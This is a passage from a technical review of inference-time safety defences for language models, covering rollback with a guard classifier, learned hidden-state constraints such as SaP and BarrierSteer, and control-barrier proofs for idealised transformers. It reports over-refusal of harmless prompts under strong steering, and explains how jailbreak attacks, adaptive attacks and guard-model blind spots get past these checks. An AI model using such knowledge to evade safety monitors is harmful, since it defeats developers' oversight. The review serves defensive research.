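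The safety figures are less reliable because the same guard model, a 13-billion-parameter classifier from the HarmBench project, both triggers the rollback and judges whether the final answers are harmful. If it misses a dangerous answer, the system doesn't intervene and the evaluation records a success. The reported rate therefore mainly measures how often the guard flags the final answers. Replacing every flagged answer with a refusal would bring that rate close to zero, but harmful answers that the guard missed could remain.

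Hu and colleagues also note that an attack that evades the guard model would prevent any rollback. They didn't test this, since they used BeaverTails prompts rather than attacks designed to evade a guard. The average wait also excludes the guard model's running time, which could be considerable because the guard is almost twice the size of the language model it checks.

### Choosing how far to go back

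Hu and colleagues tested two ways of using more time to reduce harmful answers. When they kept the buffer at 20 tokens and raised the number of attempts from 1 to 28, the share of harmful answers levelled off at around 4.5%. When they allowed only one attempt and lengthened the buffer from 20 to 60 tokens, the share fell to about 1% at an average wait of 120 tokens and was still falling. Quality declined gradually in both cases.

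The likely reason is that a longer buffer lets the model start again from an earlier point. Suppose a user asks for a story in which a chemistry teacher explains how to make a poison. The teacher promises in the second sentence to reveal every step, and the instructions start in the fifth. Deleting the last 20 tokens removes some of the instructions but leaves the promise, so the model is likely to write the instructions again on each retry. It would do better to start again from just before the promise.

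*RBCBF* (ICML 2026) focuses on choosing where to restart generation. It treats a violation at the end of a text as the result of risk that has built up along the prefix, not as a fault of the last few tokens. It uses this accumulated risk to identify the decisive prefixes and rolls back to one of them instead of a fixed distance. From there, it changes the next-token probabilities to satisfy several rules at once, combining rollback with the kind of control that Miyaoka and Inoue apply at every token.

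*RBCBF* reports fewer harmful answers than earlier rollback methods on jailbreak-style prompts, and substantially fewer cases where the violation returned after a rewrite. These prompts are a harder test than ordinary harmful questions because they are designed to push the model towards the same unsafe answer repeatedly. But the approach depends on a score that can detect risk before any harm is visible, which is harder than flagging a finished answer.

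Going further back also conflicts with showing an answer as the model writes it. CARE can delete only what is still in its buffer. If the decisive sentence came 200 tokens earlier, the system must either have withheld all 200 tokens from the user or delete text the user has already read.

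## Correcting hidden states with learned constraints

A developer can also correct the language model's hidden state z before the model turns it into next-token probabilities, whereas blocking tokens and rewriting text leave the model's internal computation unchanged. Because z is continuous, the developer can learn a safe set from labelled examples and move an unsafe state to a nearby safe one.

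### One flat boundary

The simplest safe set is everything on one side of a flat boundary. Its barrier value is b(z) = c − w·z, where the vector w and the number c are learned, much as in a linear probe. The gradient is −w everywhere, so the gradient formula for the smallest correction is exact here, and a single step moves an unsafe state onto the boundary:

z′ = z − ((w·z − c) / |w|²) · w

Cheng and co-authors proposed a closed-form linear control of this kind for language models in 2024. It requires no search and almost no computation.

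However, a single flat boundary defines the safe set only crudely. Threats, fraud and medical misinformation may produce different hidden states, and one plane may not separate them all from harmless text.

### Several boundaries at once

*Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025) uses several boundaries together in a method called SaP (Safety Polytope). A polytope is a region enclosed by flat faces, or facets, and a state counts as safe only if it lies on the right side of every facet.

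SaP passes z through an encoder, a linear layer followed by ReLU units. The output is a longer vector f, and a penalty during training keeps most of its entries at or near zero, so that each entry is more likely to stand for a single concept. Facet k requires φ_k·f ≤ ξ_k, where φ_k and ξ_k are learned. Training penalises a safe example for every facet it violates or comes too close to violating. The algorithm assigns each unsafe example one facet and penalises the example unless it clearly violates that facet.

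The training labels only mark text as safe or unsafe, but Chen and colleagues found that different facets responded to different kinds of harm. A developer can therefore get some idea of why SaP flagged a text as unsafe.

When a state violates a facet, SaP searches for the closest state that satisfies all the facets, measuring distance by the sum of the absolute changes. SaP leaves states already inside the polytope unchanged. The closest state has no simple formula because the facets are flat only in terms of f, and the ReLU units bend them in terms of z. SaP therefore approximates it by gradient descent, repeated for each token that needs correcting. The bending also makes SaP's safe set less restricted than Tran and colleagues' term "linear" suggests.

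SaP's results depend heavily on the test. Chen and colleagues trained it on 80% of the prompts from the three most successful attack methods and tested it against nine. Tran and colleagues later ran SaP as a baseline for their own method, BarrierSteer, and tested it only on harmful requests that had not appeared in training under any attack. The table gives the attack success rate, the share of adversarial prompts that obtain a harmful answer, without and with SaP:

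| Model | Test by Chen and colleagues | Test by Tran and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 12.92% → 0.26% | 6.06% → 6.88% |
| Ministral-8B | 55.77% → 3.25% | 51.19% → 23.91% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 27.57% → 11.81% | 23.89% → 5.35% |

Tran and colleagues attribute the differences from the published SaP figures to their stricter split. That explanation fits Llama 2 and Ministral, where SaP did much worse on unfamiliar requests, but not Qwen, where SaP did better, so other details of the set-up must matter too.

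Chen and colleagues also tried steering with an ordinary neural classifier of the same size in place of the polytope. The classifier was more accurate on all three models, for example 97.3% against 91.2% on Llama 2, but they conclude that accuracy in classifying states doesn't determine how well a model of the safe set works for steering. A classifier only has to put each state on the right side of the boundary, while a steering method also depends on the slope of the score and on the state that the step reaches.

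### How BarrierSteer learns its barriers

BarrierSteer goes back to ordinary neural networks but trains and uses them differently. Each barrier b_k is a small network that takes z and returns a single number. BarrierSteer uses four barriers by default, and a state is safe if all four values are at least zero. The networks have about 24 million parameters in total for Qwen2-1.5B, slightly fewer than SaP's module.

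Training minimises a sum of hinge losses. A hinge loss is zero once an example satisfies its requirement and grows in proportion to the shortfall otherwise. With [x]₊ meaning the larger of x and 0, the two parts are:

safe states: sum over k of [−b_k(z)]₊

unsafe states: [min over k of b_k(z) + ε]₊

The total adds these up over all examples, with a weight on the unsafe part. A safe state must satisfy every barrier, while an unsafe state needs to violate only one, so different barriers can exclude different unsafe states.

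Suppose two barriers have values 0.6 and −0.1 for some state, and ε is 0.5. If the label is "safe", the loss is 0.1, because the second barrier is 0.1 below zero. If the label is "unsafe", the loss before weighting is 0.4, because the lowest value should have been −0.5 or less. The safety margin ε therefore pushes unsafe examples away from the boundary at zero, but there is no such margin for safe examples. When the model is running, the required barrier value is also zero.

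The networks don't restrict their output to the range from 0 to 1, which avoids the flat slopes that make probabilities near 0 or 1 hard to use.

Tran and colleagues built their labelled data from 400 kinds of harmful request in HarmBench, a public benchmark for attacks on language models. They used 320 for training and kept 80 for testing. Each language model answered the training requests under nine attack methods. A classifier labelled each answer, and the researchers gave every token's hidden state the label of the whole answer. This produced about 2.75 million labelled states per model. The share of unsafe states varied a lot between models. It was 54% for Ministral but under 4% for Llama 2, which refused most of the requests.

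Like other scorers trained on copied labels, the barrier therefore partly predicts where an answer is going. "Scoring where a text or conversation is heading" covers that task separately.

### The correction

Control theory needs a rule for how the state moves, and nobody has a usable formula for how hidden states move from one token to the next. BarrierSteer instead uses the velocity between successive tokens, v = z_t − z_(t−1), and assumes that the controller can replace v with any other velocity u. At each token, it works at one layer of the network, the twentieth in the experiments:

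1. It computes the barrier values of the proposed state z_t. If all of them are zero or more, it does nothing.
2. Otherwise, it looks for the velocity u closest to v that meets the barrier condition ∇b·u ≥ −α·b for each barrier. This is a quadratic program.
3. It replaces the proposed state with z_(t−1) + u, and the remaining layers continue from there.

With one barrier, the program has a closed-form solution. Write s for the shortfall, which is the amount by which ∇b·v falls below −α·b. Then:

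u = v + (s / |∇b|²) · ∇b

Suppose a state has only two numbers and b(z) is the first, so the gradient of b is (1, 0) everywhere. The previous state is (0.5, 0), the proposed state is (−0.3, 1), and the steering strength α is 0.5.

- The proposed velocity is (−0.8, 1).
- The proposed state has b = −0.3, so b must rise at a rate of at least 0.5 × 0.3, or 0.15.
- Under the proposed velocity it falls by 0.8, so the shortfall is 0.95.
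- Adding 0.95 × (1, 0) gives the velocity (0.15, 1).
- The corrected state is (0.5, 0) + (0.15, 1), or (0.65, 1).

The correction leaves the second number unchanged because that number has no effect on b. It alters only what affects the barrier, so in principle it can preserve the rest of the meaning.

The first number ends up higher than before the step. When α is close to zero, so is the required rise, and the corrected state would be about (0.5, 1). Even a very small α therefore cancels the entire fall in b, and a larger α only moves the state further inward. This probably explains why tiny values of α already work well against prepared attacks.

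The calculation follows the May 2026 version of *BarrierSteer*, which evaluates the barriers at the proposed state. The February version evaluates them at the previous state, where b is 0.5. The condition then lets b fall by 0.25, and the corrected state is (0.25, 1), which matches a retention factor γ of 0.5. In the February version, a larger α lets a safe state move closer to the edge and strengthens the correction only if the previous state was already unsafe. Anyone comparing results for a given α needs to know at which state the program evaluated the barriers.

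BarrierSteer doesn't always bring the state back inside the safe set. Suppose the previous state had been (−0.5, 0) and the proposed one is again (−0.3, 1). The state has moved 0.2 towards the safe set, more than the required 0.15, so BarrierSteer leaves it at b = −0.3, and the model writes its next token from outside the safe set.

### Merging several barriers

With four barriers, the quadratic program has four conditions and no equally short formula. Tran and colleagues tried three ways to handle this. One solves the full program. Another, called Top-2, considers only the two most violated barriers, for which a longer closed-form solution exists. The default merges all barriers into one with a log-sum-exp function:

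B(z) = −(1/κ) · log(sum over k of e^(−κ·b_k(z)))

B is never higher than the lowest barrier value, so every barrier is satisfied if B is zero or more. The formula for a single barrier can then be applied to B.

The constant κ sets how closely B follows the lowest barrier value. For two barriers with values 0.3 and −0.2, a κ of 10 gives a B of −0.201, and 99% of its gradient comes from the violated barrier. If κ is 0.1 instead, B is −6.88 and the gradient is split almost evenly between the two. B then overstates the violation of 0.2 by a factor of 34, so the correction is far larger than either barrier requires. With K barriers, B is at most (log K)/κ below the lowest value. The main experiments use four barriers and a κ of 100, so the gap is at most 0.014.

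### Results against attacks

The main experiments used four open models that anyone can download: Google's Gemma-2-9B, Mistral's Ministral-8B, Meta's Llama2-7B and Alibaba's Qwen2-1.5B. Tran and colleagues distinguish two kinds of attack. Static attacks use prompts prepared in advance, here for the 80 held-out requests. Adaptive attacks search for a successful prompt while BarrierSteer is running, which is closer to what a determined attacker would do. These are the attack success rates:

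| Model | Static, no steering | Static, SaP | Static, BarrierSteer | Adaptive, BarrierSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.50% | 8.00% | 0.00% | 53.0% |
| Ministral-8B | 51.19% | 23.91% | 0.83% | 19.6% |
| Llama2-7B | 6.06% | 6.88% | 1.28% | 1.6% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.89% | 5.35% | 0.66% | 24.8% |

BarrierSteer reduced the success rate of static attacks to nearly zero on all four models. For comparison, a short reminder in the prompt to behave responsibly lowered the rate to 20.25% on Ministral and 3.22% on Llama 2, better than SaP on both models but much worse than BarrierSteer.

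The adaptive results are far less uniform. Without steering, the adaptive attack succeeded on 72% of attempts against Llama 2 and 70% against Gemma. BarrierSteer cut the rate to 1.6% on Llama 2 but only to 53% on Gemma, with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points between runs. At other values of α, Gemma's rate ranged from 64% to 73%. The apparent improvement on Gemma may therefore be chance. Yet Gemma had a perfect score against static attacks, so a static score is weak evidence of how well a defence will work once attackers can respond to it. Tran and colleagues themselves warn against reading near-zero static rates as absolute robustness.

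The paper gives α = 0.01 for this comparison, but only Qwen's figures match the rows for that value in its sweep. The figures for Gemma, Ministral and Llama 2 match the rows for α = 0.1. At 0.01, static attacks on Ministral succeed 8.6% of the time and adaptive attacks 61%, so a reader who used the stated setting would get much weaker protection for that model than the comparison shows.

BarrierSteer detects unsafe states and computes a correction for each. An experiment on Gemma helps show where the benefit comes from. Tran and colleagues kept the detector but applied the same fixed operation to every unsafe state. Adding a fixed vector lowered the static rate only from 19.5% to 18.2%, and removing a fixed direction lowered it to 12.5%, so detecting unsafe states is clearly not enough. But neither variant follows the barrier's gradient, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of the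 control-theoretic condition from the benefit of simply moving up the gradient of b.

### One classifier for labels and grades

BarrierSteer used HarmBench's 13-billion-parameter classifier both to label the training answers and to judge whether the final answers were harmful. CARE relied on the same classifier, and the same problem arises here in a milder form, because CARE consulted it during generation, whereas BarrierSteer learned from its labels beforehand and was tested on new requests. The result does show that the barriers learned something that carries over to such requests.

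However, the barriers learned to avoid answers that this classifier flags. If the classifier tends to miss harmful advice in a friendly tone, for example, the training data labels such answers as safe, the barriers don't correct them, and the test counts them as successes. Garbled answers would also pass because they are harmless. Having people or an unrelated classifier grade a sample of the corrected answers would have shown how much of the improvement is real.

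### Speed

BarrierSteer's clearest advantage over SaP is speed. With log-sum-exp merging and the full-size networks, a correction takes 2.4 milliseconds per token on an Nvidia H200 data-centre GPU. SaP takes 190.67 milliseconds, about 80 times as long. The 2.4-millisecond figure comes from the May version of the BarrierSteer paper, down from 6.08 milliseconds in the February version.

Tran and colleagues timed SaP with 100 steps of gradient descent, following its published code. Chen and colleagues write that a few steps already help substantially, so a faster, less exact SaP is possible. The gap also shrinks when measured over whole answers, because the total then includes the time to run the language model itself and many tokens that need no correction. Generating one set of test answers with Qwen took 35.3 seconds without steering, 102.1 seconds with SaP and 39.4 seconds with BarrierSteer,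 a 12% increase that many services could accept.

Merging saves more time as the number of barriers grows. With 60 barriers in a smaller configuration, solving the full quadratic program took 275 milliseconds per token, while the merged version took 9.

Adding a barrier is also quick. Collecting hidden states takes between 15 minutes and an hour, depending on the model, and training the barrier takes ten minutes at most and doesn't change the language model. A developer who discovers a new kind of misuse could therefore train a barrier for it and add it to the others, if the combination works as intended.

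### Fourteen barriers together

To test such combinations, Tran and colleagues trained 14 separate barriers for Qwen2-1.5B, one for each harm category in the WildGuardMix dataset, such as fraud, violence or copyright infringement. They tested every barrier, alone and in combination, on 1,120 held-out prompts from all 14 categories, with α at 1:

| Barriers used | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| None | 22.77% |
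| One barrier, average of the 14 | 4.74% |
| All 14, Top-2 | 10.60% |
| All 14, full quadratic program | 1.82% |
| All 14, log-sum-exp with κ = 0.01 | 0.86% |

The second row is odd because a barrier trained only on copyright reduced harmful answers across all categories from 22.77% to 5.71%, yet it can hardly have learned about violence from copyright cases. More likely, these barriers learned some general sign of a forbidden request, and at α = 1 they push the model to refuse any request that shows it. If so, the experiment is weaker evidence about combining specialised constraints than it seems.

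The last row depends on an unusual choice of κ. With 14 barriers and κ at 0.01, (log 14)/κ is about 264, so B lies roughly 264 below the average barrier value. Even if all 14 barriers had a safe value of 5, B would be about −259. Unless barrier values run into the hundreds, the merged safe set is practically empty. Once any barrier is violated, the formula gives a correction far larger than the smallest one that would restore safety. Tran and colleagues justify the small κ by arguing that it takes more categories into account. It does spread the gradient over all the barriers, but it also makes the correction larger.

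Values of κ that make B a good approximation gave worse results. With κ from 2 to 50, between 7.6% and 9.0% of answers were harmful, more than the average with a single barrier. The full program uses the barriers without distortion, so it is the fairer measure of what combining them achieves, and its harmful-answer rate of 1.82% is still good.

For the 14-category test, the paper reports harmful answers but not over-refusal or ability. The main experiment on Gemma gives some indication of how much ability might be lost. With only four barriers and α at 0.2, lowering κ from 100 to 1 cut the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, from 71% to 44%. Static attacks failed completely at both settings, so the lower κ brought no measurable safety gain against them. A κ of 0.01 exaggerates violations far more than a κ of 1, so a developer would want to know how much ability the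 model keeps before adopting it.

### What stronger steering costs

Tran and colleagues say that BarrierSteer preserves the model's abilities, and the evidence supports this for Gemma at the settings used in the main comparison. Its MMLU score stayed at 71.9%, and its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 74.2% to 73.7%. Its results for following instructions, truthfulness and conversation barely changed.

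The results differ for Qwen2-1.5B. In the next table, over-refusal is the share of 250 harmless XSTest prompts that the model refused. These prompts are worded like harmful requests, so ordinary users would see fewer refusals than the figures suggest. A dash marks a figure with no counterpart here.

| α | Static attacks | Adaptive attacks | Over-refusal | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 23.89% | – | – | 55.7% | 24.9% |
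| 0.001 | 0.20% | 56.8% | 28.0% | 55.7% | 13.0% |
| 0.01 | 0.66% | 24.8% | 29.4% | 55.7% | 13.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.06% | 12.7% | 60.1% | 50.2% | 12.4% |
| 0.3 | 0.04% | 1.3% | 69.7% | 43.6% | 10.7% |
| 1 | 0.00% | 2.7% | 76.9% | 37.8% | 7.3% |

At α = 0.001, static attacks produce hardly any harm and MMLU accuracy does not fall, but adaptive attacks still succeed more than half the time, so static attacks alone are a poor basis for choosing α. Bringing the success rate of adaptive attacks close to zero takes an α of about 0.3, at which the model refuses seven in ten of the harmless prompts. At α = 1, MMLU accuracy falls to 37.8%, so the model loses more than half of its lead over the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

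GSM8K accuracy nearly halves even at the weakest settings, from 24.94% without steering to 13.03% at an α of 0.001 and 12.95% at the 0.01 used in the main comparison. This contradicts the claim of preserved ability, although the barrier may not be the cause. The model scored 12.6% with SaP, 12.4% with a fixed vector added, and 13.1% with a fixed direction removed. Four such different interventions are unlikely to do the same damage by coincidence. The test may have run differently whenever an intervention modified the hidden states, which would make the unsteered score an unfair baseline. Without a rerun, it is unclear whether BarrierSteer removes about half of this model's arithmetic ability or almost none.

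Raising α reduces helpfulness and ability much more in some models than in others. For Llama 2, α = 0.1 stopped nearly all adaptive attacks, while over-refusal and both ability scores barely changed from α = 0.001. But Llama 2 refused over 40% of the harmless prompts at every setting, so it had less helpfulness to lose. Ministral did reasonably well at 0.1, but at 0.2 its average GSM8K score dropped from 62.6% to 10.3% and over-refusal rose from 21% to 68%. Results varied widely between runs, so an α that works with one set of trained barriers can make the model unusable with another. A developer would have to test each new set before using it.

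The February version did not measure over-refusal, which made its results look better. For Qwen, it used Top-2 with α at 0.3 and reported a static attack success rate of 0.70%, with an MMLU score only about one point below the original model's. It called the loss of ability at higher strengths "remarkably graceful". The May version repeats those figures and adds that this setting refuses 70% of the harmless prompts. MMLU did not reveal this because a model can still answer multiple-choice questions correctly while refusing most of what people ask it.

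### A guarantee with conditions

The two versions also make different claims about safety. The February version presents a theorem that a hidden state starting in the safe set stays there for all time, and calls this "safety guarantees for LLM". The proof uses the standard argument for forward invariance.

That argument assumes smooth motion, but BarrierSteer takes one finite step per token. The gradient may change during that step, so b can end up lower than the formula predicts. The February version already listed the assumed dynamics and the gap between safe hidden states and safe text among its limitations. Both were in tension with its claim of provable safety.

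By May, the guarantees claimed for *BarrierSteer* had changed. In the appendix, Tran and colleagues say that the method gives no worst-case guarantee. They also say that a corrected state may still lie outside the safe set after one step, and that later layers can still turn an apparently safe state into harmful text. The abstract listed for ICML 2026, a major machine-learning conference, makes the guarantees conditional on the learned barriers capturing the intended safety property.

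Nobody can check that condition for the barriers in these experiments. They were trained on a few hundred kinds of request and one classifier's labels, and were then applied to states that attackers were actively searching for. On Gemma, the attackers still succeeded about half the time.

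## Proofs for an idealised transformer

BarrierSteer applies a theorem about smooth motion to hidden states that jump with every new token. In *Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue* (IEEE Conference on Decision and Control, 2025), Silvestre, Rodríguez Abella and Tabuada instead replaced the transformer with a mathematical model that moves smoothly, and proved a safety theorem for that model. The paper contains no experiments and leaves the design of a controller to later work.

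### Depth as time

A transformer has one hidden state for every token in the prefix, and each layer updates all of them. Control theorists also call these hidden states tokens, so "the last token" here means the hidden state at the last position.

A layer mostly adds a change to the vector it receives instead of computing a new one from scratch. As Rodríguez Abella, Silvestre and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning from a control vantage point*, explain, this resembles Euler's method, the simplest way to solve a differential equation on a computer:

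new state = old state + step size × velocity

With more and more layers, each making a smaller change, the jumps from one layer to the next would merge into continuous motion, and the layer number would act as time. Time would then run from the first layer to the last while the network computes a single next word, whereas in CBF-LLM and BarrierSteer each time step was a new word.

In the model, attention pulls each token towards a weighted mix of the tokens, and a feedforward network moves each token separately. Earlier models of this kind left out the feedforward network. Normalisation rescales the token vectors after each layer, which keeps them on the surface of an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere).

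Silvestre and colleagues add an extra token in front of the prompt and let a controller steer only that token from layer to layer. Attention passes the effect on to the last token. A classifier scores the last token, because the transformer predicts the next word from it. The barrier value is again b = τ − r, where r is the score of the text with the predicted word added.

In causal attention, each token attends only to itself and earlier ones. Rodríguez Abella and colleagues describe results showing that the first token then determines how the whole system evolves, and that with the simplest weights, nearly every starting arrangement ends with all tokens at the first token's position. They saw a similar collapse when they passed a sentence repeatedly through GPT-2 XL, an older language model. After four passes, every position decoded to "The". The first token's influence is also a drawback,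 since moving it to keep the last token safe may move the rest of the text too.

### Control through the second derivative

Two tokens on a circle are enough to show the main difficulty. Let φ be the angle of the last token and θ the angle of the first. Suppose the last token gives both equal attention and nothing else moves it. It then slides towards the first at a speed of ½ · sin(θ − φ). Let the score be 1 − cos φ, which is lowest at an angle of zero, and let the threshold be 0.5. The last token is then safe up to 60° on either side of zero, and:

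b = cos φ − 0.5

db/dt = −½ · sin φ · sin(θ − φ)

The controller chooses u, the speed of the first token, but u appears in neither line. It first appears in the second derivative of b, in the term −½ · sin φ · cos(θ − φ) · u. Similarly, braking changes a car's speed at once but its distance from a wall only later.

The ordinary condition, db/dt ≥ −α·b, therefore gives the controller nothing to choose. Control engineers rebuild it in two stages. They define a second value:

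b₁ = db/dt + α·b

This is zero or more exactly when the ordinary condition holds. They then apply a barrier condition to b₁ itself:

db₁/dt ≥ −α₁·b₁

The input u does appear in this inequality. If b₁ starts nonnegative, it stays nonnegative. This keeps b from falling too fast, so b also stays nonnegative if it starts that way.

The safe set is now smaller because a state has to pass both tests. Suppose α is 1 and b is 0.3. If b is falling at a rate of 0.15, b₁ is 0.15 and the state counts as safe. If b is falling at a rate of 0.5, b₁ is −0.2 and it doesn't, although its harmfulness score is only 0.2.

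### The theorem and its conditions

The theorem by Silvestre and colleagues has four conditions:

1. The score is twice continuously differentiable, so its slope changes smoothly as the last token moves.
2. There is an open region D of states that contains the entire safe set, meaning every state where b and the initial b₁ are both at least zero.
3. The score has a nonzero slope at every state in D, except possibly in the interior of the safe set.
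4. At every state in D and at every depth, moving the first token can change the last token's velocity in any direction along the surface.

Under these conditions, b is a second-order control barrier function, so for every state in D, some input satisfies the inequality for b₁. If the tokens start in the safe set and the controller always uses such an input, the score never exceeds τ. The theorem does not bound the size of the input.

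The fourth condition is the hardest to check. Silvestre and colleagues prove that, for any one state and depth, it holds for almost every choice of attention weights, meaning that the exceptions have zero volume, like a line within a plane. They therefore conclude that almost every transformer of this type satisfies the theorem if the score does. Rodríguez Abella and colleagues repeat that conclusion in their survey.

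However, as Singh and colleagues point out, the exceptions can differ from state to state, and a model with fixed weights must handle infinitely many states. On the circle, for example, the first token pulls hardest when it is 90° ahead of the last, and a small movement of the first token there doesn't change the pull. Other weights can shift this peak but can't remove it, because the pull must return to its starting value as the first token travels once around the circle, and so must have a highest and a lowest point. The same reasoning works on an ellipsoid.

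Condition 4 therefore fails somewhere for every choice of weights. Some of these failures are inside the safe set, because every position of the first token counts as safe when the last token is at its least harmful position.

The failure can matter if the feedforward network also pushes the last token away from zero, say at 1 radian per unit of time. The first token can reduce that speed by at most ½, so from a safe start at 10°, the last token passes 60° in less than two units of time, whatever the controller does. Slightly different attention weights would give the same result, so this isn't one of the zero-volume exceptions, and the claim about almost every transformer is too strong as it stands.

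### A penalty for coming close

Singh and colleagues use the same model, but their region D need not contain the whole safe set, and their guarantee holds only while the tokens remain in D. The second-order condition still allows the score to stay just under the threshold, and they want to prevent this within D.

Their filter uses a Barrier Lyapunov function, a penalty that grows without bound as b approaches a safety margin ε:

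V(b) = log(b / (b − ε))

The designer also chooses a target clearance c above ε and a rate β. The filter then enforces:

dV/dt ≤ −β · (V(b) − V(c))

Without V(c) in this formula, the penalty would have to keep shrinking towards zero. That would eventually require b to exceed τ, which is impossible because the score can't be negative.

The inequality amounts to a minimum rate of change for b. With the settings from the simulation (ε = 0.1, c = 0.3 and β = 2), the values are:

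| b | Penalty V | Minimum rate of change of b |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.22 | −0.73 |
| 0.40 | 0.29 | −0.28 |
| 0.30 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.12 |
| 0.15 | 1.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.11 | 2.40 | 0.04 |

Above the target, b may fall, but below it, b must rise. Very close to the margin, the penalty is huge but the required rate is small, because even a slight rise in b greatly reduces the penalty.

The controller still can't set the rate of change of b directly. The filter therefore applies a barrier condition to the surplus, the actual rate minus the required one, and computes the smallest change to u that satisfies it. If the surplus starts at zero or more, the penalty never rises above the larger of its starting value and V(c). Since a lower penalty means a higher b, this gives a floor:

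b(t) ≥ min(b(0), c)

A state that starts at 0.45 never falls below 0.3. One that starts at 0.2 never falls below 0.2 and reaches at least 0.279 after one unit of time.

The theorem requires a smooth score whose slope is nonzero throughout D. The first token must also be able to change the last token's velocity in any direction throughout D. At the start, b must be above ε and already changing at the required rate or faster. A system could check both starting requirements from the prompt before generating anything, but the theorem does not apply to prompts that fail them. The controller must act continuously, with no limit on its strength.

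### A simulation with two tokens

Singh and colleagues tested the filter on two tokens on a circle with one attention head, using the score from the example above. They ran 150 trials with each method, and additional trials in which an adversary disturbed the first token's input. Control effort is the root-mean-square value of u.

| | Second-order barrier | Barrier Lyapunov filter |
|---|---|---|
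| Median closest approach to b = 0 | 0.080 | 0.340 |
| Mean closest approach to b = 0 | 0.138 | 0.298 |
| Trials that crossed b = 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Trials that breached the margin of 0.1 | – | 1.3% |
| Control effort | 0.43 | 24.2 |
| Crossed b = 0, disturbance of 0.10 | 55% | 18% |
| Crossed b = 0, disturbance of 0.20 | 78% | 65% |

The last token typically came within about 5° of the threshold with the older method and stayed about 27° away with the new one. However, the new method used 56 times the control effort, equivalent to the first token circling almost four times per unit of time. Singh and colleagues expect most of this effort to occur close to the threshold, where it is useful. Some of it may instead occur at positions where the first token has little effect, because the correction grows without bound there.

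The comparison omits a simpler alternative, which is to lower τ from 0.5 to 0.4 in the second-order method. This would also aim to keep b above 0.1, measured from the original threshold. It wouldn't bring b back up to a target clearance, but it might need far less effort.

The protection also weakens quickly under disturbance. With a disturbance of 0.10, the new filter breached its margin in 42% of trials. Singh and colleagues prove that the filter can stay above its floor under a disturbance of known size if it tightens its condition in advance, but they ran these trials without the tightening.

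Even without a disturbance, two of the 150 trials breached the margin, which the theorem rules out. Singh and colleagues suggest that sampling is the cause. The theorem assumes that the correction updates continuously, but the program computes it at intervals, so the tokens keep moving under an outdated correction between updates. The resulting error shrinks in proportion to the interval, but close to the margin the required rate changes so steeply that even a small error can matter. They left the obvious test, a rerun with shorter intervals, for future work. Their explanation is plausible, but the theorem also gives no guarantee for a trial that leaves D.

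Control engineers have studied this problem for machines. *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (2021) states that meeting the usual condition only at the sampling times doesn't guarantee safety. *Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2024) adds a buffer to the condition to cover what happens between samples. *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) instead allows a slightly larger safe set and proves that the system stays inside it if the sampling error is small enough.

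### What the model leaves out

A simulation can use shorter intervals, but a trained transformer has a fixed number of layers. According to Rodríguez Abella and colleagues, the continuous model is the limit of a network as the number of layers grows and the steps shrink. For learned weights, the proofs of convergence need further assumptions, such as that the weights change smoothly from layer to layer. *A First-Order Mean Field Control Analysis of Transformer Layers under Cross-Entropy Training* (2026) bounds the gap between the layered and continuous versions of a transformer, also under regularity assumptions.

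Real transformers may not meet such assumptions. *Suppressing Final Layer Hidden State Jumps in Transformer Pretraining* (2026) reports that hidden states jump at the last layer and that the jump grows during training. For a model with 170 million parameters, the jump rate rose from 1.93 to 7.24 when training used ten times as many update steps on the same amount of text. A jump at the last layer is especially hard for this method to handle because a correction computed at one layer first affects the last token two layers later. The controller would therefore have to correct for the jump in advance.

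Some results for the continuous model still hold with discrete layers. *Asymptotic Analysis of Discrete-Time Self-Attention Dynamics in Transformers* (Altafini, 2026) shows that a simplified layered model has the same types of resting points as the continuous one, with similar stability. The predicted behaviour also appeared with the attention weights of ALBERT, a language model whose layers all share the same weights, although the test left out the feedforward part. But these results describe where tokens settle after many layers, which is a coarser property than whether b stays above a margin at every layer.

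The two safety papers disagree about causal attention. Singh and colleagues list it as something they don't model, while Silvestre and colleagues, in the earlier paper, say their results hold with or without it. The earlier paper seems right, because the proof depends on how the last token responds to the first, and the last token attends to all the others in either case.

The proof also omits the random choice of words, which is a bigger gap. It ends with the last token's state at the final layer. The language model then turns that state into probabilities and may draw a word other than the one the classifier scored. CBF-LLM avoids this by checking each candidate. Each new word also starts another pass through the network, with a new starting state and a new score function. The starting requirements must then hold again, and neither theorem shows that they will, so the guarantee covers only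 the computation of a single word.

The proof also doesn't limit how fast the controller may move the first token. With a speed limit, the filter might have no permitted correction, and Singh and colleagues claim no guarantee for that case. Even without a speed limit, the first token's pull on the last token is bounded because the first token can't leave the ellipsoid. The pull also depends on the last token's attention weight on the first, which would be only a thousandth in a 1,000-token prompt with equal attention. *What's the Magic Word?* (2023), an earlier control-theoretic study of prompts, derived a condition on which outputs of an attention layer are reachable. The condition's threshold grows in proportion to the number of control tokens, which suggests that steering several tokens could help.

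Control also disappears where the score is flat or the first token's pull is at a peak. Singh and colleagues propose checking in advance that a certain determinant is nonzero throughout D, to confirm that the first token can move the last in any direction. This check isn't sufficient, because it doesn't account for the first token being confined to the surface. In the circle example, the determinant is nonzero even when the tokens are 90° apart and control is lost.

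### What the proofs establish

Singh and colleagues prove that, in their smooth model, one steerable token can keep a score a fixed distance below its threshold for as long as the theorem's conditions hold. They make no claim about the safety of deployed language models.

An engineer can use this to decide what to monitor. The score must be low at the start, and b must also be changing at an acceptable rate. A system could refuse a prompt that fails this test, or stop when the tokens leave the region where the controller works. Breaches are also easier to diagnose. In the simulation, a breach meant that some assumption had failed, which left the researchers with a short list of possible causes, whereas a successful attack on BarrierSteer gives much less indication of what went wrong.

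Developers could also build transformers that fit the theory better. The steerable first token already changes the architecture, and Rodríguez Abella and colleagues describe training penalties that discourage abrupt changes between layers. Neither change would make the classifier better at identifying harm. After their failed attempts with image classifiers, Gadginmath and colleagues concluded that an unreliable barrier function makes it impossible to guarantee safety in the intended sense.

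## Scoring where a text or conversation is heading

A filter that scores only the text so far may react too late, even with an accurate classifier. By the time the harmful words are about to appear, the model may have no harmless way to continue.

### A harmless prefix with no safe ending

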